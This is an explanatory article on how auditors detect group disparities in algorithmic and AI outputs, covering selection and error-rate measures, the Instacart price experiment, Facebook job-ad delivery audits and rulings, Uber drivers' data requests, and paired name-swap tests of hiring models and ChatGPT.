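# Detecting disparate AI outputs when no counterfactual baseline exists

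## What a hidden disparity is and which comparisons are missing

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to score and rank people, set their prices and decide their applications. A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in the outputs they receive, whether or not anything justifies it. It can go unnoticed for years because each person sees only their own result, and nobody sees what that person would have received as a member of another group. That missing result is the counterfactual baseline. It is almost never recorded, so anyone looking for a disparity has to reconstruct it from other data.

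Suppose Amina, who belongs to an ethnic minority, asks a bank for a loan. A model scores her application at 612, below the bank's cut-off of 620, and a loan officer tells her that the bank has refused. Her file shows a middling income, two years in her current job and one late payment, any of which might explain the score. The officer has the same file and knows no more than she does. The file would look the same whether the model took off forty points for the late payment or for her postcode, which tracks ethnicity. He can say in good faith that he has never treated anyone differently, and she cannot show that he is wrong. Social psychologists call her position "attributional ambiguity". *Perceiving Subtle Sexism*, by the law professor Brake, explains that the term covers uncertainty about whether an outcome reflects something about oneself or other people's prejudice.

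### Four missing comparisons

Amina does not know what the bank told anyone else. If she could compare the results of a few hundred applicants and see that the bank approved 65% of one group and 40% of another, she would at least know that a disparity exists. The bank can check its own records, but an outside auditor is closer to Amina's position. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) list restricted data access as a common obstacle for auditors, and their own audit relied on files that a government agency agreed to share. Plaintiffs also need access to data. *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA* (2025), a US law article, suggests that they are best placed to keep defendants honest if they can get the testing data. Where no one will share data, volunteers can pool their own results, as shoppers did in an experiment on grocery prices.

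Pooling leaves some doubt because the two groups may also differ in income or debt. Resubmitting Amina's application with only her ethnicity changed would remove much of that doubt, but she cannot do this without lying to the bank. The bank can easily do it if it runs the model itself, but may not be able to if it buys its scores from a vendor. Nobody can repeat the test on a human officer who remembers the case. An auditor can submit made-up applications if the system accepts applications from the public. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues point out in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* that such comparisons are also rare in everyday life. For example, a bystander may see a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but not know how the same official treats everyone else.

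Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which. Amina knows her own ethnicity, but the bank may have no record of it, in which case an auditor working from the bank's files won't have one either. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is uncertain how the two laws interact. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another US law article, reports a consensus that blinding a model to race or sex will not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding the information makes bias harder to detect. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) lists several ways to look for disparities when group data is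 missing. An organisation can ask people directly, infer their group from observable features, compare outcomes using signals correlated with group membership without labelling any individual, link its records to a dataset that does hold the attribute, or search the data for patterns that distinguish groups.

Finally, suppose that Amina would have repaid every instalment. The refusal was then a mistake, and the bank may be making that mistake more often with her group than with others. Neither she nor the bank can tell, because she never received the loan and so has no repayment record. Even an auditor with full access to the bank's files could not find one. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data that contain true outcomes only for the people who received a particular decision.

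### Selection rates and error rates

The usual measures of disparity are simple fractions. The counts below are invented, and they include how many refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender could not observe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 120 | 35 |
| Would repay, refused | 30 | 15 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 5 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 45 |
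| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable output. The bank approved 130 of 200 applicants in group A, or 65%, and 40 of 100 in group B, or 40%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so for group B it is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies set out in 1978 for hiring decisions, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The rule does not adjust for sample size, even though one approval in a group of five applicants changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points.

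Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It is practical for audits because checking it takes only the outputs and each person's group, not knowledge of who would have repaid a loan. Holstege and colleagues applied it to a Dutch algorithm that flagged students for checks on their grants. They tested whether students with a non-European migration background were as likely to be labeled "high risk" as other students.

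Equal error rates are a different standard, and checking it does require the true outcomes. Among people who would have repaid, the bank wrongly refused 30 of 150 in group A (20%) and 15 of 50 in group B (30%). Among those who would have defaulted, it wrongly approved 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 5 of 50 in group B (10%). Reich (2021), in *The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proves that when predictions are uncertain, groups with higher average outcomes typically receive more false positives (here, wrongful approvals) and groups with lower averages more false negatives (wrongful refusals), even if no one intends this. She proposes gathering more data, which she shows can eliminate the disparity and widen access to loans.

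The two standards can also conflict. If the bank brought both of group B's error rates to 20%, matching group A, it would approve 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones. The selection rate would be 50% and the impact ratio 0.77, still under the four-fifths line. If it instead approved 65 people in group B to equalise selection rates, at least 15 of them would default, because only 50 in the group would repay. The rate of wrong approvals would then be at least 30%, against 20% in group A. Calling a system "biased" therefore means little unless the auditor names the measure. In practice the choice of measure often depends on the available records, which include approvals far more often than whether the people refused would have repaid.

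### When a disparity is discrimination

The table does not show that the bank has discriminated. Three quarters of group A would repay, compared with only half of group B. Whether a lender is entitled to act on such a difference depends on how it measured the risk and what alternatives it had. Discrimination is a disparity, or a difference in treatment, that someone with the standing to judge has found wrongful or unlawful.

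Lawyers distinguish direct discrimination, where the protected attribute is itself the ground for worse treatment, from indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a 2012 case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that differentiating by part-time work in occupational pension schemes was indirect discrimination, since women made up more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain. The Dutch student algorithm worked in a similar way. It gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those living near their parents. None of these three characteristics refers to origin, but together they affected students with a non-European migration background most, and this went unnoticed for more than ten years. Under EU law, an organisation can justify indirect discrimination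 by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so a bad impact ratio is a reason to investigate but does not establish that the discrimination was unlawful.

Economists instead classify discrimination by motive. In an example from an article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, a manager who passes over a young woman because he prefers working with young men is practising taste-based discrimination. If he passes her over because he thinks women are more likely to leave and start a family, it is statistical discrimination. A model fitted to past repayments can produce something like statistical discrimination even if nobody at the bank is prejudiced. According to the same article, economists' standard tools detect what a biased individual adds at one particular point in a process. The National Academy of Sciences' *Measuring Racial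 Discrimination* also covers discrimination that accumulates across domains and over time. Amina's middling income could be an example, if an earlier employer underpaid her. The loan model would then pass on the effect of that underpayment even while scoring everyone's income by the same formula.

### What people notice

Psychological research, much of it about women's jobs and pay, suggests that people often can't sense a disparity from their own treatment, so complaints are unlikely to reveal most disparities. Brake reviews this research and concludes that people more typically under-perceive gender bias than over-react to it. One reason is that working women tend to compare themselves with other working women, so pay that is low for the whole group looks normal. In one study she describes, women who set their own pay for a task without knowing the going rate paid themselves 61% of what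 men did. Courts, however, have often assumed that employees know at once when an employer has wronged them. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the 180 days for filing a pay claim ran from the original pay decision, a rule that Congress undid in 2009.

Faye Crosby, a psychologist then at Smith College, found the same blind spot in a survey of 182 men and 163 women of comparable age, education, training and job level. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them called sex discrimination a serious social problem. Only 13 felt that they and all women were shortchanged, according to Gilbert's University of Michigan news article, *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*.

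That could be a defence against an unpleasant thought. But Crosby and her colleagues (1986) also showed that the layout of the evidence matters when the observer has nothing at stake. Students read about a hypothetical company with sex discrimination in all ten of its departments. Half saw the figures on sex, performance and salary in one large table, and half saw them one department at a time. The students who saw the large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination. Gilbert gives no sample or effect sizes, so the size of the difference is unclear, though later experiments point the same way. Rutte et al. (1994), in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, also used ten departments and found that people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. People had more trouble when the underpayment did not reverse the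 order, for example when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not by enough. Rutte and Messick (1996), in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, confirmed in two more experiments that the amount and format of information both affect judgements of fairness.

A bias too small to see in any one decision can still produce a large disparity. Welle and Heilman's *Formal and Informal Discrimination Against Women at Work* describes a 1996 computer simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich in which men and women were equally qualified and bias against women accounted for 5% of the variance in promotion decisions. Women made up more than half of the workforce at the lower levels but 29% seven levels further up.

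Aggregate figures can also mislead people who see only half of them. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on this. In one, 448 Americans read about a school principal choosing teachers from a pool that was 20% female, with men and women equally qualified. The principal hired half the applicants, and women made up 20% of both the hired and the rejected, so the hiring was even-handed. Some participants learned the make-up of the hired group and others that of the rejected group, though anyone could work out one from the other. On a scale where 5 meant no discrimination, higher numbers meant discrimination against women and lower numbers meant discrimination against men, the average was 5.64 among those who saw the hires and 4.53 among those who saw the rejections.

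Hsee and Li attribute this to two habits. People neglect the side they are not shown, and they expect the side they do see to split evenly. If *A* is the minority's percentage among those accepted and *R* its percentage among those rejected, judged discrimination against the minority is roughly 50 − *A* for people who see the acceptances and *R* − 50 for people who see the rejections. These judgements differ by 100 − (*A* + *R*). When the decision-maker accepts exactly half the pool, *A* + *R* is twice the minority's percentage in the pool, so the predicted gap is 60 points for a 20% minority and zero for an even pool. The effect did vanish with an even pool. In another experiment, with 604 participants, it also vanished among those asked to calculate the missing half before judging, but it persisted among the others, who got only a prompt to "take a moment to think" about the case.

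Judging firms only by the people they hired can reverse their ranking. Hsee and Li imagine two firms that each hire half their candidates. At firm A, women are 30% of those hired and 10% of those rejected. At firm B, they are 40% of those hired and 60% of those rejected. Firm A looks worse for women if we count only the hires. But per hundred candidates, firm A hired 15 of 20 women and 35 of 80 men, while firm B hired 20 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men, an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. Readers can easily make this error when a company publishes only the make-up of its workforce, and outsiders usually lack the applicant figures needed to correct it.

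Earlier studies had conflated how well observers tell biased decisions from sound ones with how readily they report bias. Jakob and colleagues measured the two separately. Their participants first learned a company's rule that an average above 3.5 on three performance scores earned a pay raise. They then reviewed 256 close cases, each with a portrait, a name, the scores and a panel's decision, and flagged the decisions that looked biased. In the first study, the panel denied raises to half of the deserving women and granted them to half of the undeserving men. The 247 participants did fairly well. Their measured sensitivity corresponds to an average participant flagging about three in four of the unjust decisions and one in six of the just ones. But they had the rule and the scores, which Amina lacks.

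Participants suspected bias more readily in denials than in grants, whether or not the employee deserved the raise, and more readily when the panel had refused a woman or rewarded a man. In a second study, where the panel favoured women instead, this extra suspicion about refused women and rewarded men nearly disappeared but did not reverse. A later study removed the familiar story of women being denied raises. Its panel assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, and the mistakes were tied to gender exactly as before. The 240 participants caught individual mistakes at least as well as in the pay task, but the link with gender had no significant effect on which cases they flagged, and afterwards they rated the panel as close to unbiased. Jakob and colleagues infer that people notice this kind of pattern only when they share an expectation about who gets hurt. If that also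 holds for automated decisions, a reviewer who can see every decision could still miss a disparity affecting a group that no one thinks of as a likely victim.

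## Comparing the results that many people received

Unlike the participants in those experiments, who could see every decision, outsiders usually see none, so they have to collect results from the people who received them. Auditors have four main ways to do this, which differ in how much they hold constant between the people compared.

An auditor can have volunteers all ask a system for the same thing at the same moment, so that a price rise for everyone isn't mistaken for a price that depends on the buyer. The volunteers still differ in whatever the system knows about them, such as their address or past purchases. Automated accounts remove most of those differences. The auditor opens many new accounts, gives half of them one profile and half another, and uses a program to make them all behave alike. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering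 Job Ads*, describe a 2015 experiment of this kind by Datta and colleagues, in which Google accounts set to female saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. Such accounts take a lot of work to create, and most platforms' policies forbid them. They also have no real past, so an audit that uses them can miss a disparity that builds up from years of a person's behaviour.

The other two methods use records of past activity. In the first, people donate screenshots, exports from their accounts or data from a browser extension. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool that labour organisers use to collect pay records from ride-hailing drivers. In the second, people in the EU and the UK request their own data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Neither method holds anything constant, because everyone used the system at different times and for different things, so the analyst has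 to adjust for those differences afterwards. But the records cover real use over long periods, and a legal request can reveal information that the company never shows its users.

### The Instacart experiment

In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, a US economic policy group, worked with Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union to test the grocery platform Instacart. They ran five tests, each at a single Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call for four of them and met in a conference room in Washington, D.C. for the fifth. In each test, everyone selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their cart at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices without paying. 437 people sent in data, but many files were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store, so the analysis used data from 193 people.

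Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One box of corn flakes at a Washington Safeway cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of the shoppers saw the lowest total, $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93 for the same groceries. The results from the conference room looked the same as those from the video calls, so the volunteers' physical location probably doesn't explain the differences.

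At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. If Instacart had drawn each price separately for each shopper, few baskets of that size would have matched, so it had probably assigned people to price lists. The screenshots would look the same whether it assigned them at random or by customer profile.

In a reply printed in Groundwork Collaborative's report, Instacart said it assigns customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and uses no personal or demographic data. It added that consumer-goods companies advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to set discounts. The investigators had asked the volunteers about their age, race, gender and income, and checked whether any of these predicted the prices. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful.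 This fits Instacart's account but supports it only weakly, because the online tests had about 45 usable participants each, so a group that made up a tenth of them would have had four or five members per store. Some of the analysis also left out participants because the team had not collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

The experiment therefore established that people received different prices for the same groceries, but not that any demographic group paid more. To show that Black shoppers do, for example, an auditor would need many more Black and white shoppers in each test, recruited independently of the prices they see. The auditor would also need to test the same people repeatedly to find out whether the same shoppers keep getting high prices. With Instacart's assignment records, the auditor could answer much of this directly.

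Repeated tests would also help interpret the most quoted number. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) puts the possible cost to a household of four at about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends. Judging by the totals published for each store, 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. A household would therefore pay $1,200 more than another only if it was always in the most expensive group and the other was always in the cheapest. This would rarely happen if households are assigned to groups at random and reassigned often.

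Testing a claim about groups would even mean giving up one of the controls that made the experiment convincing. All the volunteers in a test chose the same store, so if Instacart charged more at stores in mainly Black neighbourhoods, they would all have seen the higher prices and could not have noticed the difference. To detect it, volunteers would have to order from the stores they actually use, and researchers would have to account for ordinary differences in costs between those stores.

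### Who sees a job advert

Pooling screenshots works badly for job ads, because someone who never saw an ad has nothing to send in. But Facebook tells advertisers what share of an ad's audience were men and women, so an auditor can make the comparison by buying ads. The campaign group Global Witness did this in France and the Netherlands (*New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). It specified only that the ads should go to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Facebook also required it to choose a campaign objective, and it picked the one that shows an ad to the people Facebook predicts are most likely to click on the link.

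In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women and 96% of those who saw one for a mechanic were men, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented Global Witness there. Across six countries, including India and South Africa, men made up 90.9% of the audience for the mechanic ads and women 78.6% of the audience for the preschool teacher ads, according to Ekklesia. Arab News' *Facebook slammed over sexist job advertising* (2021) reports that in an earlier UK test, the audience was 96% men for a mechanic's job and 95% women for a nursery nurse's.

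Meta, Facebook's owner, responded to the 2023 findings by saying that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. Global Witness had not done so, so this does not explain the results. But a lopsided audience can have causes other than the platform's algorithm. More men than women may be online when the ad runs, or rival advertisers may outbid it for women's attention. Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* presents evidence that, on average across the world, advertisers pay more to reach women than men. An ad on a fixed budget could therefore reach more men even if the algorithm took no account of gender.

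These explanations don't fit the Dutch results very well, because they would tend to push every ad the same way, and the receptionist and mechanic ads went in opposite directions. A better objection is that the two jobs need different skills. If most trained mechanics are men, Meta could argue that its algorithm was simply finding qualified people.

### Separating the algorithm from other causes

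Imana and colleagues designed their audit to meet that objection. They ran pairs of ads for jobs that require similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differ in gender balance. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. Both ads targeted the same roughly gender-balanced list of people at the same time, so a shortage of women online or competition from other advertisers to reach them would affect both ads equally. The wording and images were neutral, and each ad linked to a real vacancy.

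Ideally the researchers would have compared each ad's audience with the qualified people who were online at the time, but only the platform knows who they were. The pairing makes this unnecessary. If the platform isn't favouring one gender for either job, the share of women should be about the same in both audiences, whatever it is. Call the two shares *s*₁ and *s*₂, the numbers of times the ads were shown *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the share of women in both audiences combined *s*. The test statistic is then

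*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. In one run on LinkedIn, women accounted for 232 of 426 showings of the Instacart ad (54.5%) and 233 of 474 showings of the Domino's ad (49.2%). That gives a *Z* of about 1.59, so the gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. The formula assumes that the showings are independent of each other, which only the platform could check.

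LinkedIn tells advertisers the counties of an ad's viewers but not their genders. The researchers built their list from North Carolina's voter records, taking only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender. In other runs they swapped the halves. LinkedIn hides counties with very few viewers, so in the run above the researchers could not classify more than 40% of the showings of either ad.

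They repeated the test with software engineers at Netflix and Nvidia and with sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer, running each pair three times on each platform. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one run did, and it was barely over the threshold. This difference makes it less likely that the method caused the Facebook result.

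The advertiser's chosen objective could still explain part of the skew. The researchers had first chosen "conversions", which tells Facebook to look for people likely to act on the ad. They ran the Facebook ads again, this time to reach as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew. An employer who chooses conversions may therefore be making the skew worse without knowing it, though much of it remains when the objective is reach. Global Witness had chosen clicks, which may partly explain its very lopsided figures.

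Even this design can't show why the algorithm behaves as it does, as The Intercept (2021) pointed out. Facebook told the outlet that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, which may be true. If women click on grocery ads more often than on pizza ads, an algorithm that predicts clicks accurately will produce this skew, and fewer women will learn about the job at Domino's.

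### The Dutch and French decisions

Two European equality bodies decided in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory. One of them, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, ruled on 18 February and did not require outside researchers to explain the algorithm first. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the decision, Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect gender discrimination, which Meta's Irish subsidiary then had to refute. Meta failed to do so. The Institute held that the company has a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to act against this. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not rebut the claim that this could promote stereotyping.

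This division of the burden suits outside audits because campaigners can measure a skew but cannot see the company data that would explain it. The Dutch tests did not settle the question of qualifications, but they were enough to require Meta to answer it.

The French Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender and called this indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it was doing, according to NDTV. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

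An earlier case in the United States suggests that a remedy should measure how many people in each group see an ad, as well as the difference between groups. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads and agreed to change how it delivers them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the new system with real ads and found that it reduces differences between groups, but that advertisers pay more for each person they reach, so the same budget reaches fewer people. Suppose an ad used to reach 600 men and 400 women and now reaches 350 of each. The disparity has disappeared, but 50 fewer women see the ad. The settlement also counts how many times an ad is shown rather than how many different people see it, so showing it twice to the same woman counts the same as showing it to two women. The evaluation proposes another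 method that reached more people in every group at lower cost.

### What Uber drivers found in their own records

Workers on digital platforms have the same difficulty as Amina several times a day. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in the UK, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and it stopped showing drivers the fare. One driver learned from his passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but Uber has since barred drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

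Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this by obtaining drivers' data through legal requests. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, and analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The response to each request typically came as 40 to 45 files. These contained the passengers' fares but no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their timestamps.

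Uber had said that its average share remained stable, and the pooled data confirmed that the mean was still 25%. But the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share also tended to be larger on expensive trips. Drivers could not have discovered any of this from the average alone, which is all that Uber began to disclose in the app in late 2024.

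The researchers had records for 114 drivers covering the year before and the year after the change. Average hourly pay in this group fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers earning less and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues do not claim that the new pricing caused the drop, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing too. They found no clear difference in hours or experience between the drivers who gained and those who lost. As with Instacart, the data show that people fared differently but don't link the differences to a protected attribute. Only 4% of the participants, about ten drivers, were women, which is too few for a useful comparison with the men.

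### Volunteers, access and changing systems

All this evidence except the ad tests comes from people who chose to take part. This makes it harder to estimate how many people are affected, but it matters little for showing that a system treats people differently, since two screenshots of the same eggs at different prices are enough. Drivers who sign up with a workers' rights group may already have had trouble with Uber, in which case 93 out of 114 would overstate the share of all drivers who lost out. The finding about expensive trips is less affected because it compares trips rather than drivers. The Instacart volunteers had to handle a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once, and more than half of the submissions were unusable. If older people dropped out more often, the comparison by age may have covered only those who are good with computers.

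Platforms can also make the data harder to get. *FairFare* lists rising charges for access and bans on researchers' accounts among the obstacles. Legal requests avoid some of these obstacles, but Binns and colleagues report that they often needed complaints to regulators and help from lawyers to get platforms to answer. Imana and colleagues followed the rules by buying ads like any other customer. They spent almost $5,000 and needed several months to prepare.

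The system may change between runs. An ad platform uses data from each campaign to predict who is likely to respond, so the first run can affect the results of a second run with the same audience. To avoid this, Imana and colleagues generally used a fresh but equivalent audience for each run. Instacart told Groundwork Collaborative that its price tests on Target's goods had ended, so nobody can rerun those two tests under the same conditions.

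Records from the past can change as well. In February 2022, a column labelled "original fare" in Uber's files kept its name but stopped matching what passengers had paid, and the commission charges disappeared from the payment files. Binns and colleagues noticed because they had checked the earlier figures with individual drivers and knew that the commissions had always added up to the advertised rate. They had to leave a year of trips out of their calculation of Uber's share.

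## Changing one attribute and running the system again

The drivers and shoppers who pooled their results differed in more ways than an analyst could adjust for. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor submits two versions of the same case that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results.

Social scientists have tested employers with fictitious job applications since around 1970. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Half carried names common among white Americans and half names common among Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.67.

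An employer who received the same résumé under two names would have noticed, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random. Because the résumés also differed in quality, the study needed thousands of them to average out those differences. An auditor can give a model the same résumé under both names, as many times as needed, because the model retains nothing from earlier runs unless its operator has given it a memory.

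### The test for yes/no decisions

Suppose Amina's bank takes 1,000 past applications and makes two copies of each, one with a name typical of the majority and one with a name typical of her minority. It changes nothing else, runs every copy through the model and compares the two decisions for each application.

| | Minority name approved | Minority name refused |
|---|---|---|
| Majority name approved | 340 | 60 |
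| Majority name refused | 30 | 570 |

The model approved 400 applications under the majority names and 370 under the minority names, a difference of 3 percentage points. In 910 pairs the name made no difference to the decision. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 90. If the names had no systematic effect, each of those flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 90 tosses of a coin. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

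(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about once in 20 times, and a value of 10 or more about once in 600. The bank can be confident that the names affect the results, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5 points.

Pairing makes a large difference here. If the bank had compared two separate groups of 1,000 applicants each, with approval rates of 40% and 37%, the formula that Imana and colleagues used for job ads would give a *Z* of 1.38, well below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance.

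The 3-point difference is a net figure. The decision changed in 90 pairs (9%), 60 in one direction and 30 in the other. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, the name change caused all 90. But a language model's answers can vary even when the input doesn't, so the bank should also run some pairs of identical files. If the decision differs in 6% of those, most of the 90 changes are probably noise. However, noise changes decisions equally often in both directions, so it can't explain the 60 to 30 split.

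A net figure can also hide effects that cancel. If a hiring model favoured women as receptionists and men as mechanics, as Facebook's ad delivery did, equal numbers of decisions could flip each way, giving a test statistic of zero. The auditor would have to test each job separately to detect this. The test also needs a variety of applications and names. A thousand pairs made from only 100 applications are not independent, and if every minority copy has the same name, the result may reflect something peculiar to that name.

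### User names in ChatGPT

McNemar's test needs two possible decisions, one better for the person, but a chatbot asked for a story or a project idea can give any number of acceptable answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the paired test to this problem in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), using six of the company's models. OpenAI has since moved on to newer models but has kept using a version of the test.

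ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time of the study it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message from real conversations and replayed it with different stored names, generating several responses each time. The names suggested one of two genders and one of four racial or ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic or white.

One message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time when the user's name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley. A user named Ashley who received classroom activities would have had no reason to suspect that her name had affected the response.

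The researchers had a second language model compare the responses, partly so that fewer people would have to read private chats. They gave it the message, two responses and the groups being compared, such as women and men, but not which response had gone to which group. It then chose one of three answers: giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. In an earlier version, the researchers had also told the model who received which response. It labelled nearly any difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Withholding this information reduced the problem, and rating every pair in both orders reduced any preference for whichever response came first.

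Some harmful-looking pairs will turn up by chance. If Ashley and Anthony each had a 50% chance of getting engineering projects, a quarter of all pairs would give her education and him engineering, and another quarter would do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

net score = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

The score is zero when both users have the same chances. If Anthony gets an engineering response 95% of the time and Ashley gets one 50% of the time, and the rater flags every mismatched pair, the score is 0.50 × 0.95 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.45. As in McNemar's test, flips that happen equally often in both directions cancel. Averaging the score over many messages gives the model's overall rate.

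The score depends on what the rating model classifies as harmful, so a diverse group of people also rated pairs from publicly available chats. The rating model's scores closely matched theirs for gender but less well for some kinds of racial stereotype, so the gender results are more trustworthy. A low score for race could mean that the chatbot rarely stereotypes, or that the rating model misses stereotypes that people would recognise.

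Many differences are not stereotypes, or have not been recognized as such. To find these, the researchers repeatedly showed the rating model samples of responses to the two groups and had it suggest short descriptions of how the responses differed. They kept descriptions that fitted one group's responses significantly more often than the other's, and called them "axes of difference". Examples include using more technical terminology and writing a story with a female protagonist. The procedure can reveal unexpected differences, but someone still has to decide whether they matter.

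Eloundou and colleagues also had the responses rated on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and found no significant differences between groups. Auditors who checked only quality would therefore have found no disparity in ChatGPT's responses. But the classroom activities suggested to Ashley may be as accurate and clear as the circuits suggested to Anthony and still point her towards a different career.

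The rates also varied by task. The researchers sorted messages into 66 common tasks in nine domains, and the rater found harmful stereotypes most often in open-ended writing, such as stories. That makes sense because a request to fix code leaves less room for assumptions about the user. An overall average can easily hide this variation. If stories made up 5% of use and had a net score of 0.02, while everything else scored zero, the average would be 0.001. But if all 66 tasks are tested separately, about three would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The tasks also covered only about a third of messages, so the breakdown provides little information about the rest.

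Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for better responses, greatly reduced the stereotypes. More recent results show less clear progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test with more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. The user gives a typically male or female name, then makes a request, and GPT-4o compares the responses. GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 scored 0.00997 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.0088. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the next model performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two.

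OpenAI divides these scores by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary use. Before the division, GPT-5.4's score was 0.088, or about nine more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones in every hundred. The divided score is a rough guess at how the model behaves in ordinary use. It may also be too low for newer models, because OpenAI chose the prompts for the weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model could have improved on all of them while developing stereotypes they don't cover. The published test also compares only male and female names, so it provides no update on race.

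### Biases that appear only in realistic prompts

A model can pass a paired test because the test is too simple. In earlier experiments, a language model decided whether to interview a candidate, and a short instruction against discrimination removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the test with real résumés from the information technology sector, changing the names to suggest Black or white, male or female candidates. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

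In the simple version, four openly available models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. One of them, Mistral Small 24B, went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap when Meta's details were added and the instructions not to discriminate stayed the same. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

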